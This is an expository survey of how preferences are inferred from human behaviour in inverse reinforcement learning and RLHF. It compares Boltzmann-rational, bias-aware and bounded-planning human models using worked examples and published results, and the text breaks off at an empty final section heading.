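# Do richer cognitive models of humans improve inferred preferences?

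## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or choose. AI researchers took it up because goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It argues that there is no obvious way to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and that a rough approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well on the formula without satisfying the person. The alternative is to collect evidence about the goal and fit a goal to that evidence.

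Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's preferences from their actions. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to choose between two outputs, fit a reward model to the choices, and then train an AI system to score well on that reward model. Developers use RLHF to train language models.

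Both methods use the same three objects. A *reward function* represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each outcome, or to each step along the way. A *policy* is a rule of behaviour that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *human model* is the assumed rule by which a person's reward function produces their policy. An inference algorithm applies this rule in reverse to infer the reward function from behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call the human model a planner, while Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call it a behavioural model.

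Every method of inferring preferences from behaviour requires the designer to assume a model of human preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the designer does this "implicitly or explicitly".

### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula

The cleanest way to write the inference is with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, human model) × P(reward)

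The last term, the prior, is how plausible each candidate reward function was before anyone observed the person's behaviour. The middle term, the likelihood, comes from the human model and is the probability that someone with that reward function would have behaved as this person did. Multiplying the two for each candidate and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the behaviour.

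*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies Bayesian inference to IRL. It estimates a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single best guess, because behaviour usually fits several rewards. In its four-state example, a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same actions. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), methods for large problems often keep only the reward function that makes the data most probable, which scales better. Both approaches use the human model to calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under a given reward function.

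The usual choice of human model is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

Here *a* is an option, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect choice as β grows. In a task with many steps, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the future reward if the person acts as well as possible from then on. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a maximum-entropy derivation of the formula and use it to interpret many kinds of feedback, including somebody switching a robot off.

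With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies. Write V for value:

P(A) = exp(βV_A) / [exp(βV_A) + exp(βV_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))]

Taking the logarithm of the odds makes it simpler still:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β(V_A − V_B)

With β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is standard in RLHF. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Under the model, the better option is chosen 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4.

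The formula uses only the difference between the options' values. Adding 100 to every value leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can determine scores only up to an added constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. Doubling every value while halving β also changes nothing observable, so comparisons can't determine the scale of the values separately from β. Some of what looks like information about a person's wants is therefore a convention the researcher chose.

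### What the data look like

In IRL, the data are records of action. Ramachandran and Amir use a list of pairs, each containing a situation the person was in and the action they took. The data could be a driver's steering through a merge or a player's moves in a game.

RLHF data are records of human judgements. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, typically answering in three to five seconds. For language models, each record contains a prompt, the response the rater preferred, and the one they rejected.

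Jeon and colleagues treat both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set. In a comparison, the person chooses between the two options shown, while in a demonstration they choose from everything they could have done. Because that set is much larger, a single demonstration typically rules out more reward functions than a single comparison. But the researcher can't observe this set and has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong inferences about their preferences.

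### One set of choices, several preferences

A small example shows how much the human model matters. A person chooses repeatedly between option A, which is worth 4 and arrives immediately, and option B, which is worth R and arrives in three steps. The person picks A 73% of the time, and the researcher wants to infer R.

The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. If β = 1 and the person doesn't care about delay, then 4 − R = 1, so R = 3 and the person likes A better.

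Now suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward that arrives after t steps the weight 1/(1 + kt). Many behavioural studies find that this fits people better than the constant discount rate that most IRL work assumes. With k = 1, the person perceives B as worth R/(1 + 3) = R/4. The equation becomes 4 − R/4 = 1, so R = 12. B is worth three times as much as A, but the person keeps passing it up because it is three steps away.

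Both models predict a 73% share for A but rank the options in opposite orders, and no amount of further data on this same choice would distinguish between them. Ordinary exponential discounting at 10% a step also flips the ranking, giving R ≈ 4.1 and putting B narrowly ahead.

Then there is the person who never looks three steps ahead. For that person B is worth nothing at the moment of choice, whatever R is. R drops out of the equation, and the choices carry no information about it. (With β = 1 such a person would pick A 98% of the time, so a 73% share would count against this model. But β is rarely known. Set it to 0.25 and the fit is perfect again.)

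| Human model | Perceived value of B | Inferred R | Predicted share for A | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting, β = 1 | R | 3 | 73% | A |
| Exponential discounting, 10% a step, β = 1 | 0.729 R | 4.1 | 73% | B, barely |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1, β = 1 | R/4 | 12 | 73% | B |
| Foresight of two steps, β = 0.25 | 0 | anything | 73% | unknown |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose R is equally likely to be 3 or 12, and the person chooses A once. A researcher who assumes no discounting is then more than 99.9% sure that R = 3, because someone who doesn't discount would almost never take 4 over 12. A researcher who assumes hyperbolic discounting is only 57% sure. After a hundred choices, 73 of them for A, the first researcher is even surer that R = 3. The second now favours R = 12 by more than a hundred trillion to one, so at least one of them is confident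 in a wrong answer.

The tie in this example comes partly from testing only one delay. If B were offered with no delay, the undiscounted model would still predict that the person takes A 73% of the time, while the hyperbolic model would predict that the person almost always takes B. But more varied data don't always settle which reward function is correct. A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single that function out. Skalse and Abate prove that the reward functions of people who discount non-exponentially are often not identifiable, even when the researcher has the right human model. In nearly any environment, for any true reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but makes a different course of action best for someone who discounts at a constant rate.

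Reading R = 12 as "the person really prefers B" assumes that discounting distorts the person's choice. The person may simply dislike waiting, in which case taking A is not a mistake. An impossibility theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot, in general, distinguish between these explanations.

### Four kinds of human model

The *Boltzmann-rational model* assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. A *bias-aware model* adds a specific systematic error, such as overvaluing the near future. A *bounded-planning model* limits how far ahead a person looks, how much they search, or what they attend to. A *learned human model* replaces a hand-written rule for how people choose with one fitted to data.

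These types of model overlap. Skalse and Abate treat bounded planning as a form of discounting that gives rewards up to *n* steps away a weight of 1 and later rewards a weight of 0. The richer models also usually keep the Boltzmann noise. In the example above, the person who discounted hyperbolically still chose by the Boltzmann formula, applied to the perceived values instead of the real ones. So the dispute is mostly over what to add to random error, and whether the addition is worthwhile.

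### Three ways to score an inference

"Better" has at least three meanings in this literature, and papers often slide between them.

*Reward error* is the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. Hong and colleagues measure it as the squared distance between the two sets of reward parameters. Chan and colleagues mostly use log loss, which is low when the posterior puts high probability on the true reward. *Return* is the true reward a system earns when it acts on the inferred reward function, and *regret* is how far that return falls below the best possible return. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the fitted model predicts what the person will choose.

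If the true value of R in the example is 12, the undiscounted model has a reward error of 9, even though it perfectly predicts the choices it was fitted to. A system that uses this model will give the person A, for a return of 4, when B would have returned 12. A cruder method that estimated R = 5 would have a reward error of 7, which is hardly better, but a system using it would pick B and get the full return of 12.

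That second case can mislead, because a system can earn a good return even when its reward function is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the system can reach A, it goes there and looks perfectly aligned. If A is blocked, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. The opposite failure also happens, when the inferred reward is right but the training that follows goes badly, and the poor result is blamed on the inference.

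Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure, EPIC, that compares two reward functions directly. It removes differences that can never change the best policy, such as overall scale, and then calculates how well the functions correlate. They prove that a small enough EPIC distance guarantees low regret, provided that the comparison covers the situations the system will meet. Low regret doesn't guarantee a small EPIC distance, because in a world where actions make no difference, regret is zero however wrong the reward function is.

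Chan and colleagues report both reward error and return for a simulated driver who merges into traffic while planning 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, so their results give an example of how far the two can differ in practice. They scored the inferred reward by its cosine similarity to the true reward, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

| Driver's planning horizon | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Normalised return |
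| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most accurate reward function did not earn the highest return. At seven steps, the inferred reward was mostly wrong, yet the return fell much less than the similarity did. These results come from one driving task with four reward settings, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight, but a paper that reported only return would leave a very different impression from one that reported only similarity.

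Predictive accuracy deserves the most suspicion, because it is the easiest of the three to measure. In RLHF it usually means the share of held-out comparisons that a reward model ranks the way the rater did. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low error on the data guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, regret is still large under some realistic data distributions. This happens mainly because training moves the system towards outputs that were rare in the data, where nobody has checked the reward model.

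Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, only roughly predicted results after training. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found one reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy measures only whether pairs are in the right order, not how far apart their scores are. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the outputs that a language model is likely to produce, which makes training very slow. This is a problem of optimisation and has little to do with what people want, so a disappointing result after training is weak evidence against a human model.

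The safest practice is to report more than one measure of a model's performance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed a new model of how people compare clips of behaviour. It tested whether the model predicted real people's choices and, separately, whether the reward functions learned from those choices led to better policies.

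### Why most experiments simulate people

Reward error and return both need the true reward function. For a real person, nobody has it.

Asking people about their preferences doesn't solve the problem. Chan and colleagues imagine collecting pairs of behaviour and reward function from human subjects and testing whether an algorithm can predict one from the other. The experimenters would have to infer the reward functions from the subjects' reports or actions, using assumptions about the subjects' biases. If those assumptions were wrong, the algorithm would be tested against the wrong reward functions. The experimenters also can't assign a bias to a subject, because real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

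Researchers test preference inference on simulated people. They choose a reward function and a human model, generate behaviour from the two, and compare the reward function the algorithm infers from that behaviour with the one they hid from it. Ramachandran and Amir did this in 2007 with one simulated agent that had not quite finished learning its task and another that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Christiano and colleagues used both human contractors and a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They could measure success numerically only on tasks with a known reward. For new tasks, such as a backflip, they had to judge the result by eye, and they noted that tasks without a known reward are the ones where the method would be useful.

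Researchers can partly get around this problem by giving real people a goal. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, and treated the position of the pad as the unknown reward. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The experimenters could measure the effect of this real human error because they had placed the pad themselves. This method assumes that the players wanted what the game told them to want. That is reasonable for a landing pad, but the method is much less help with what makes a good answer to a medical question or a good apology, where no experimenter knows the correct answer. For such cases Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward function on a large set of human data and grading other methods against it, but the stand-in also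 depends on a human model.

A simulated person obeys the chosen human model exactly, so an algorithm that assumes the same model has an advantage it would not have with a real person. If a researcher generates choices from a hyperbolic discounter, and a hyperbolic model then recovers R = 12 where the undiscounted model recovers 3, the experiment has measured how much a correct model improves the inference. It provides no evidence about whether the hyperbolic model is correct for people.

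## The case for treating people as noisy maximisers

The Boltzmann model is plainly too simple as a description of how people think. The case for using it is that its formula follows from weak assumptions and that, with enough data, it can recover preferences well even when those assumptions are somewhat wrong.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad, adding a pie may draw choices away from both, but the ratio between them should stay at two to one. The axiom implies the ratio rule, as Decision Science News describes in an account of Luce's work. Under this rule, each option has a positive strength, and the probability of picking it is its strength divided by the sum of all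 the strengths. If each strength equals exp(β × value), the ratio rule becomes the Boltzmann formula.

The axiom doesn't constrain choices between only two options, because there is nothing to add or remove. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* explains that a different condition, the product rule, constrains these choices by requiring odds to multiply. If a rater prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be about 7.3 to 1, or 88%. A researcher can check this by collecting all three comparisons, and people's choices don't always satisfy the rule. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities matter in different pairs. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

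Luce's rule also follows from a model of noise in a person's judgement. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that each option produces an impression equal to its value plus random noise, and that the person picks the option with the strongest impression. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that this model gives exactly Luce's rule if the noise follows a skewed curve called the double exponential. Thurstone assumed a normal curve instead, but the predictions are almost identical for choices between two options, so the exact shape of the noise hardly matters for RLHF data.

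IRL researchers reached the formula from statistics. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn which routes drivers prefer. They described each route by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of these. Suppose the drivers average five miles of motorway and three left turns a trip. Countless probability distributions over routes have those averages, and many of them favour particular routes for no reason that appears in the data. Ziebart's team chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. When each turn has a certain outcome, that distribution is

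P(route) ∝ exp(reward of route)

Fitting the weights is then a convex problem, so an algorithm that keeps improving the fit can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best fit overall. Each step compares the average features of the drivers' routes with those the model predicts. If the drivers use motorways more than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, two patterns of driving with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A system that matches the drivers' averages therefore does as well as they do on those trips, even if they aren't Boltzmann-rational. It does no better, because it reproduces the effect of their mistakes.

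Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. Applying the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction gave 77%, and predicting the fastest route gave 72%. The gain in predictive accuracy was modest, and the test could not check whether the inferred rewards were correct, because nobody knew the drivers' true reward functions.

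The two Boltzmann versions differ in what counts as an option. If a driver has three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road, the whole-route version gives each route a probability of one third, while the junction version gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. The same choices can therefore imply different preferences depending on which version is used.

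Under the maximum-entropy argument, researchers should use everything they know and assume nothing else. This is a rule for handling ignorance, so it isn't evidence about how people behave. It also implies that a researcher who knows that people overvalue the near future should put that into the model.

### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a researcher knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. The most even distribution over choices with that shortfall is again the Boltzmann distribution, and each ε corresponds to one β. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.1 to β ≈ 2.2.

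They go too far in concluding that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality "are in fact equivalent". A person who always takes the 9 from options worth 10, 9 and 0 has an average loss of 1. A Boltzmann-rational person with the same average loss takes the 10 about 52% of the time, the 9 about 42% and the 0 about 6%. An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model would infer that the first person likes the 9 best.

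The more useful part of the paper is a recipe for reading feedback. The researcher lists the options the person was choosing among and translates each one into something the robot could do. After that, the same formula applies to very different behaviour:

| What the person does | Options | What the choice implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The chosen clip probably has the higher reward |
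| Demonstrates a task | Every path they could have taken | This path probably beats most of the others |
| Pushes a robot arm | Every push they could have given | The path, bent to fit this push, beats the path bent to fit other pushes |
| Switches the robot off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping here beats carrying on |
| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise, or scold | The robot did better, or worse, than the person expected |

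A system can combine all of this evidence by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of behaviour. This assumes that the errors are independent given the reward function. The assumption fails when someone misunderstands the task, because the misunderstanding causes related errors in every kind of behaviour.

### What more data can fix

The formula also takes little computation. In RLHF, the loss for each comparison is −log P(the response the rater preferred), which engineers can compute from the difference between two scores without simulating how the rater thinks. The loss is convex if the reward is a weighted sum of features. It isn't convex if the reward is a neural network, but engineers can still train the network with standard methods on as many comparisons as they can collect. Raheja and Pochhi list several alternatives to standard RLHF that keep the Bradley-Terry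 model, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The statistical argument is that random errors cancel. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, and β = 1. A rater who makes only random errors picks A 62% of the time. A second rater adds 1 point to whichever answer appears first, and B always appears first. B then looks better by 0.5, so this rater picks A only 38% of the time.

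| Number of comparisons | Chance that the majority favours A, random error only | Chance that the majority favours A, with the lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 25 | 90% | 10% |
| 101 | over 99% | under 1% |

More data improves the Boltzmann model's estimate from the first rater but worsens its estimate from the second. With unlimited comparisons, the model infers the correct gap of 0.5 from the first rater and an incorrect gap of −0.5 from the second, both with complete confidence.

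Designers can sometimes turn a rater's bias into noise by shuffling the order of the answers. If each answer appears first half the time, the second rater picks A 60% of the time, and the inferred gap is about 0.4, which has the correct sign but is slightly too small. Shuffling doesn't help if the bias is towards something in the answer itself, such as confident wording.

### Fitting β instead of assuming it

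Researchers often leave β at 1, or fix it at some other value for every kind of feedback. A wrong value matters most when it is too high. Suppose somebody mistakenly chooses an option worth 2 less to them than the best one. With β = 1, the probability of that choice under their true reward function is at most 14%. With β = 5, it is at most 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake can lead the algorithm to nearly rule out the true reward function. Setting β too low mostly leaves the algorithm less certain than it could be.

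*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured how much fitting β helps. The simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the reward function gave each colour a value. Because behaviour alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, the experiment began with a calibration phase. Each simulated person pursued four known reward functions and gave feedback five times on each. The algorithm picked the β that best fit this feedback, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

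The experiment compared a default of β = 1, the fitted β, and an "oracle" given the true β or, for biased people, the exact bias. The score was regret, scaled so that 0 matches knowing the true reward function and 1 matches acting at random. When people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β did about as well as the oracle. It did far better than the default when those people were very noisy.

The biased people are the harder test. Some were myopic and heavily discounted the future. Some had an extremal bias, focusing on the most intense moments of an experience, and others were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. When the algorithm learned from demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the myopic and extremal people but not for the optimists and pessimists. For people with both myopia and the extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and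 0.05 with the oracle. Error margins of about 0.1 are too wide to separate the last two, but the fitted version did much worse than the oracle in many of the single-bias settings.

Fitting β helps here, even though it doesn't represent the bias, because it makes the algorithm infer less from each choice. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for myopic people, most of the advantage of fitting disappeared, and when they raised it to 5, the advantage grew.

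They also looked at why fitting β fails. For optimists, the best β changed from one reward function to another, so a value from the calibration phase didn't carry over. For extremely myopic people, β was stable and the Boltzmann model predicted behaviour accurately, but it did so about equally well under every candidate reward function, so its accuracy didn't help identify the right one.

The study included seven real people, who pursued reward functions that the experimenters gave them. Fitting β significantly improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These results are encouraging, but the sample was very small, and the experimenters deliberately made the demonstrations hard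 by using time pressure and slippery controls.

Fitting β also changes which type of feedback a system should ask for. Jeon and colleagues had found in simulations that demonstrations were most useful early on, and comparisons were most useful later, to fine-tune the inferred preferences. Ghosal and colleagues found in their simulations that this order held only for fairly rational people. A very noisy person giving a demonstration can do anything and will often do something uninformative, whereas a comparison can limit them to two relevant options.

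### A separate β for each annotator

RLHF data come from many annotators, some more careful than others. A fitted β can vary by annotator, and some researchers go further and have a language model set it for each comparison. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, also let it go below zero. In their model, the probability that annotator *k* prefers A to B is

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α_k(R_A − R_B))]

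where α_k is the annotator's reliability. A positive α_k works like an ordinary β, and a value near zero means the annotator is guessing. A negative value means they consistently favour the worse option, in which case their answers become useful once the algorithm reverses them.

Only the product of reliability and reward difference affects the prediction, so reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If three annotators favour A and one favours B, collecting more comparisons won't show whether A is better and one annotator is adversarial, or B is better and three are adversarial.

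Hosseini and colleagues break the tie by starting every annotator at equal trust and every reward at zero, so that the first update follows the majority. This recovered the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated annotators and one adversarial one, but failed in all 200 when three of the four were adversarial. Even with the reliable majority, starting from large random rewards gave the right direction only 36% of the time.

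This works like a vote, so if most annotators share a bias, the algorithm will learn the bias as part of the reward and may discount or even reverse the choices of any annotator who doesn't have it. The method also assumes that everyone shares one reward function, so it can't distinguish an annotator with unusual tastes from an unreliable one. Raheja and Pochhi report that if the annotators fall into hidden groups with different preferences, pairwise choices can't identify the groups, and researchers need rankings of three or more responses.

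### The objection from psychology

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that changing β isn't nearly enough. They want human models to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A conscientious person may judge an AI system differently than a careless person would. A doctor may check medical information more carefully than somebody using a phone assistant, and anyone's answers may change as they get tired or learn how the system works. A separate β for each person and task could capture differences in how consistent people are, but not changes in the direction of their mistakes.

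The objection is right about people, but it doesn't come with a replacement model. Lindner and El-Assady pose eighteen research questions and offer no model that answers them. They say neuroscience is not yet usable for this purpose and much of psychology is too broad, and they concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder.

A crude model is also easier to check. It has only one parameter, β, to estimate, and it makes predictions that can visibly fail, such as the product rule. If β fitted on one known task is very different from β fitted on another, something other than random error is affecting the choices. This check would have detected the optimists in the grid experiment, but not the extremely myopic people. A model with a dozen psychological parameters can fit more behaviour, so it is harder to notice when it is wrong.

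*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further against the simple model, claiming that if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, inferring the correct reward from behaviour alone is impossible. That is too strong. If people's noise follows Thurstone's bell curve, the Boltzmann model is strictly false, but with enough comparisons it still puts any two options in the right order. The paper proposes a model of systematic error that predicts people's behaviour better. It says this should improve reward learning too, but leaves that test to future work.

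## The case for writing known biases into the model

Fitting β can make an algorithm rely less on a biased person's choices, but it can't correct for the direction of the bias. A researcher who knows which way people err can write that error into the human model, and the algorithm can then account for it when inferring the reward function.

### Changing one term of the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation describes how a perfectly rational person would plan. The value of a situation *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever situation comes next:

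V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × [r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is a possible next situation, P(s′) is the probability that the action leads there, r is the reward for getting there, and γ is a discount rate just below 1. The sum averages over all possible next situations, and the max picks the action with the best average. A computer solves the equation by starting with guessed values and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

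Chan and colleagues produce a range of biases by altering this equation one piece at a time:

| Bias | Piece of the equation | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of control | P(s′) | P(s′)ⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | P(s′) | P(s′) × exp(ω[r + γV(s′)]), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Loss aversion | r | log(1 + gain), or −c × log(1 + loss) |
| Extremal bias | r + γV(s′) | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) |
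| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γV(s′) | [r + V(s′)] / [1 + kV(s′)] |

Each formula has a parameter for the strength of the bias. With n = 2, a person plans as if a move that works 80% of the time worked 94% of the time. In a fair coin flip between values of 1 and 0, an optimist with ω = 1 expects to win 73% of the time, and a pessimist with ω = −1 expects to win 27% of the time. Someone with loss aversion of c = 2 turns down an even chance of winning 20 or losing 10, although the gamble gains 5 on average. An observer unaware of loss aversion would conclude from the refusal that the person values the prize at less than 10.

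To infer preferences, the algorithm solves the altered equation once for each candidate reward function. Each solution predicts how a person with that reward function and bias would behave. The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each reward function is, given the person's observed behaviour.

Even a named bias can be written as different equations. In the hyperbolic formula above, a single reward of R that is t steps away has a perceived value of R/(1 + ktR), whereas the standard hyperbola gives R/(1 + kt). The extra R makes people discount large rewards faster than small ones. With k = 1 and a delay of three steps, a reward of 12 has a perceived value of 0.32 and a reward of 4 has one of 0.31, so the person values them almost equally. The original formula included a scaling factor that prevents this, but Chan and colleagues left it out.

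Even with the scaling factor, the formula fitted real choices poorly. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, asked 25 people to choose between money now and hypothetical payments spread over several years. Discounting each payment separately and adding up the results fitted the choices better than the step-by-step formula (p < 0.001), which Alexander and Brown had themselves invented. Constant-rate discounting fitted best for seven people, and the other 18 were split among five hyperbolic formulas. The data were noisy and the differences in fit were small, so a researcher who picks one equation for everybody is partly guessing.

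### Temptation and false beliefs

A hyperbolic discounter's preferences change as time passes, so the researcher also has to decide whether to model the person as anticipating the change. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym where membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit, one step after exercising, is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, compared with 0 for staying at home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

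A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change, so they buy the membership and never use it. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and doesn't join. A *resolute* person joins and sticks to the plan. All three have the same reward function and discounting, yet the sophisticated person behaves exactly like someone who gets nothing out of exercise.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an algorithm that infers a person's preferences without assuming in advance that the person is biased. Its unknowns are how much the person likes each of several restaurants, what they believe about which are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are free of time inconsistency, naive about it or sophisticated about it. The algorithm calculates the probability of the person's observed walk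 through town under each combination of values on a grid, and produces a joint posterior over all the unknowns.

In one walk, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way. This route makes little sense for a rational person, because another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. The algorithm infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donuts, since she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the donuts up close.

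Beth goes to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. She may be a sophisticated planner who is avoiding temptation. But if her route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The algorithm allows for both explanations, and only the second implies that she likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check against, so they compared the algorithm with people's judgements of the same walks. A group of 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed, and who had seen earlier evidence that the walker liked the cafe, rated temptation as the best explanation. People without this background more often suggested that the walker had false beliefs or simply liked one shop. The algorithm ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

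In the last experiment, 50 human judges watched someone choose donuts twice and the cafe once. Of these, 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the cafe, and the algorithm gave that preference a probability of 59%. Evans and colleagues present this as support for their model, but 27 out of 50 is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The result is better evidence against the rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since nearly all the judges would have said donuts if they had followed it. The judges could also be wrong about the person's preference in the same way as the algorithm. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

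### People who misunderstand the controls

A person can plan perfectly and still act badly if they are wrong about what their actions do. To model this, we replace the real P(s′) in the Bellman equation with the probabilities the person believes. Models of the illusion of control and optimism do this with a fixed formula. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) instead estimates the person's beliefs from data.

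In the first stage of the method, people do tasks with known goals, and the algorithm estimates the beliefs about the controls that would make their actions most sensible. In the second stage, it holds those beliefs fixed and infers the reward function in a new task. The first stage needs several different goals because, with only one, a belief that every button leads straight to the target could explain any behaviour.

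Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a simulated person in a 7-by-7 grid whose buttons were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard IRL failed to learn the reward function from this person's behaviour, but it succeeded when the person's beliefs were first estimated from tasks with known goals and then added to the model. An algorithm that tried to learn the beliefs and the rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method, so the method's success depended heavily on the tasks with known goals.

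They also recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used the estimated beliefs to infer where each player was trying to go, and had the computer choose the thrusters to take the craft there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The assistance for each player used a model fitted to data from earlier players. A model fitted to the player's own data was the same, which suggests that people share this misjudgement.

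This is some of the best evidence that a bias model can help real people, but the experiment measured landings and didn't infer anyone's reward function. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, so some of the improvement may have come from making the game easier.

The method assumes that the person's mistaken beliefs don't change, but a beginner's will. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model a person who acts poorly at first and improves with experience. They prove that some algorithms can learn such a person's preferences with guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

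### How much a bias model can gain or lose

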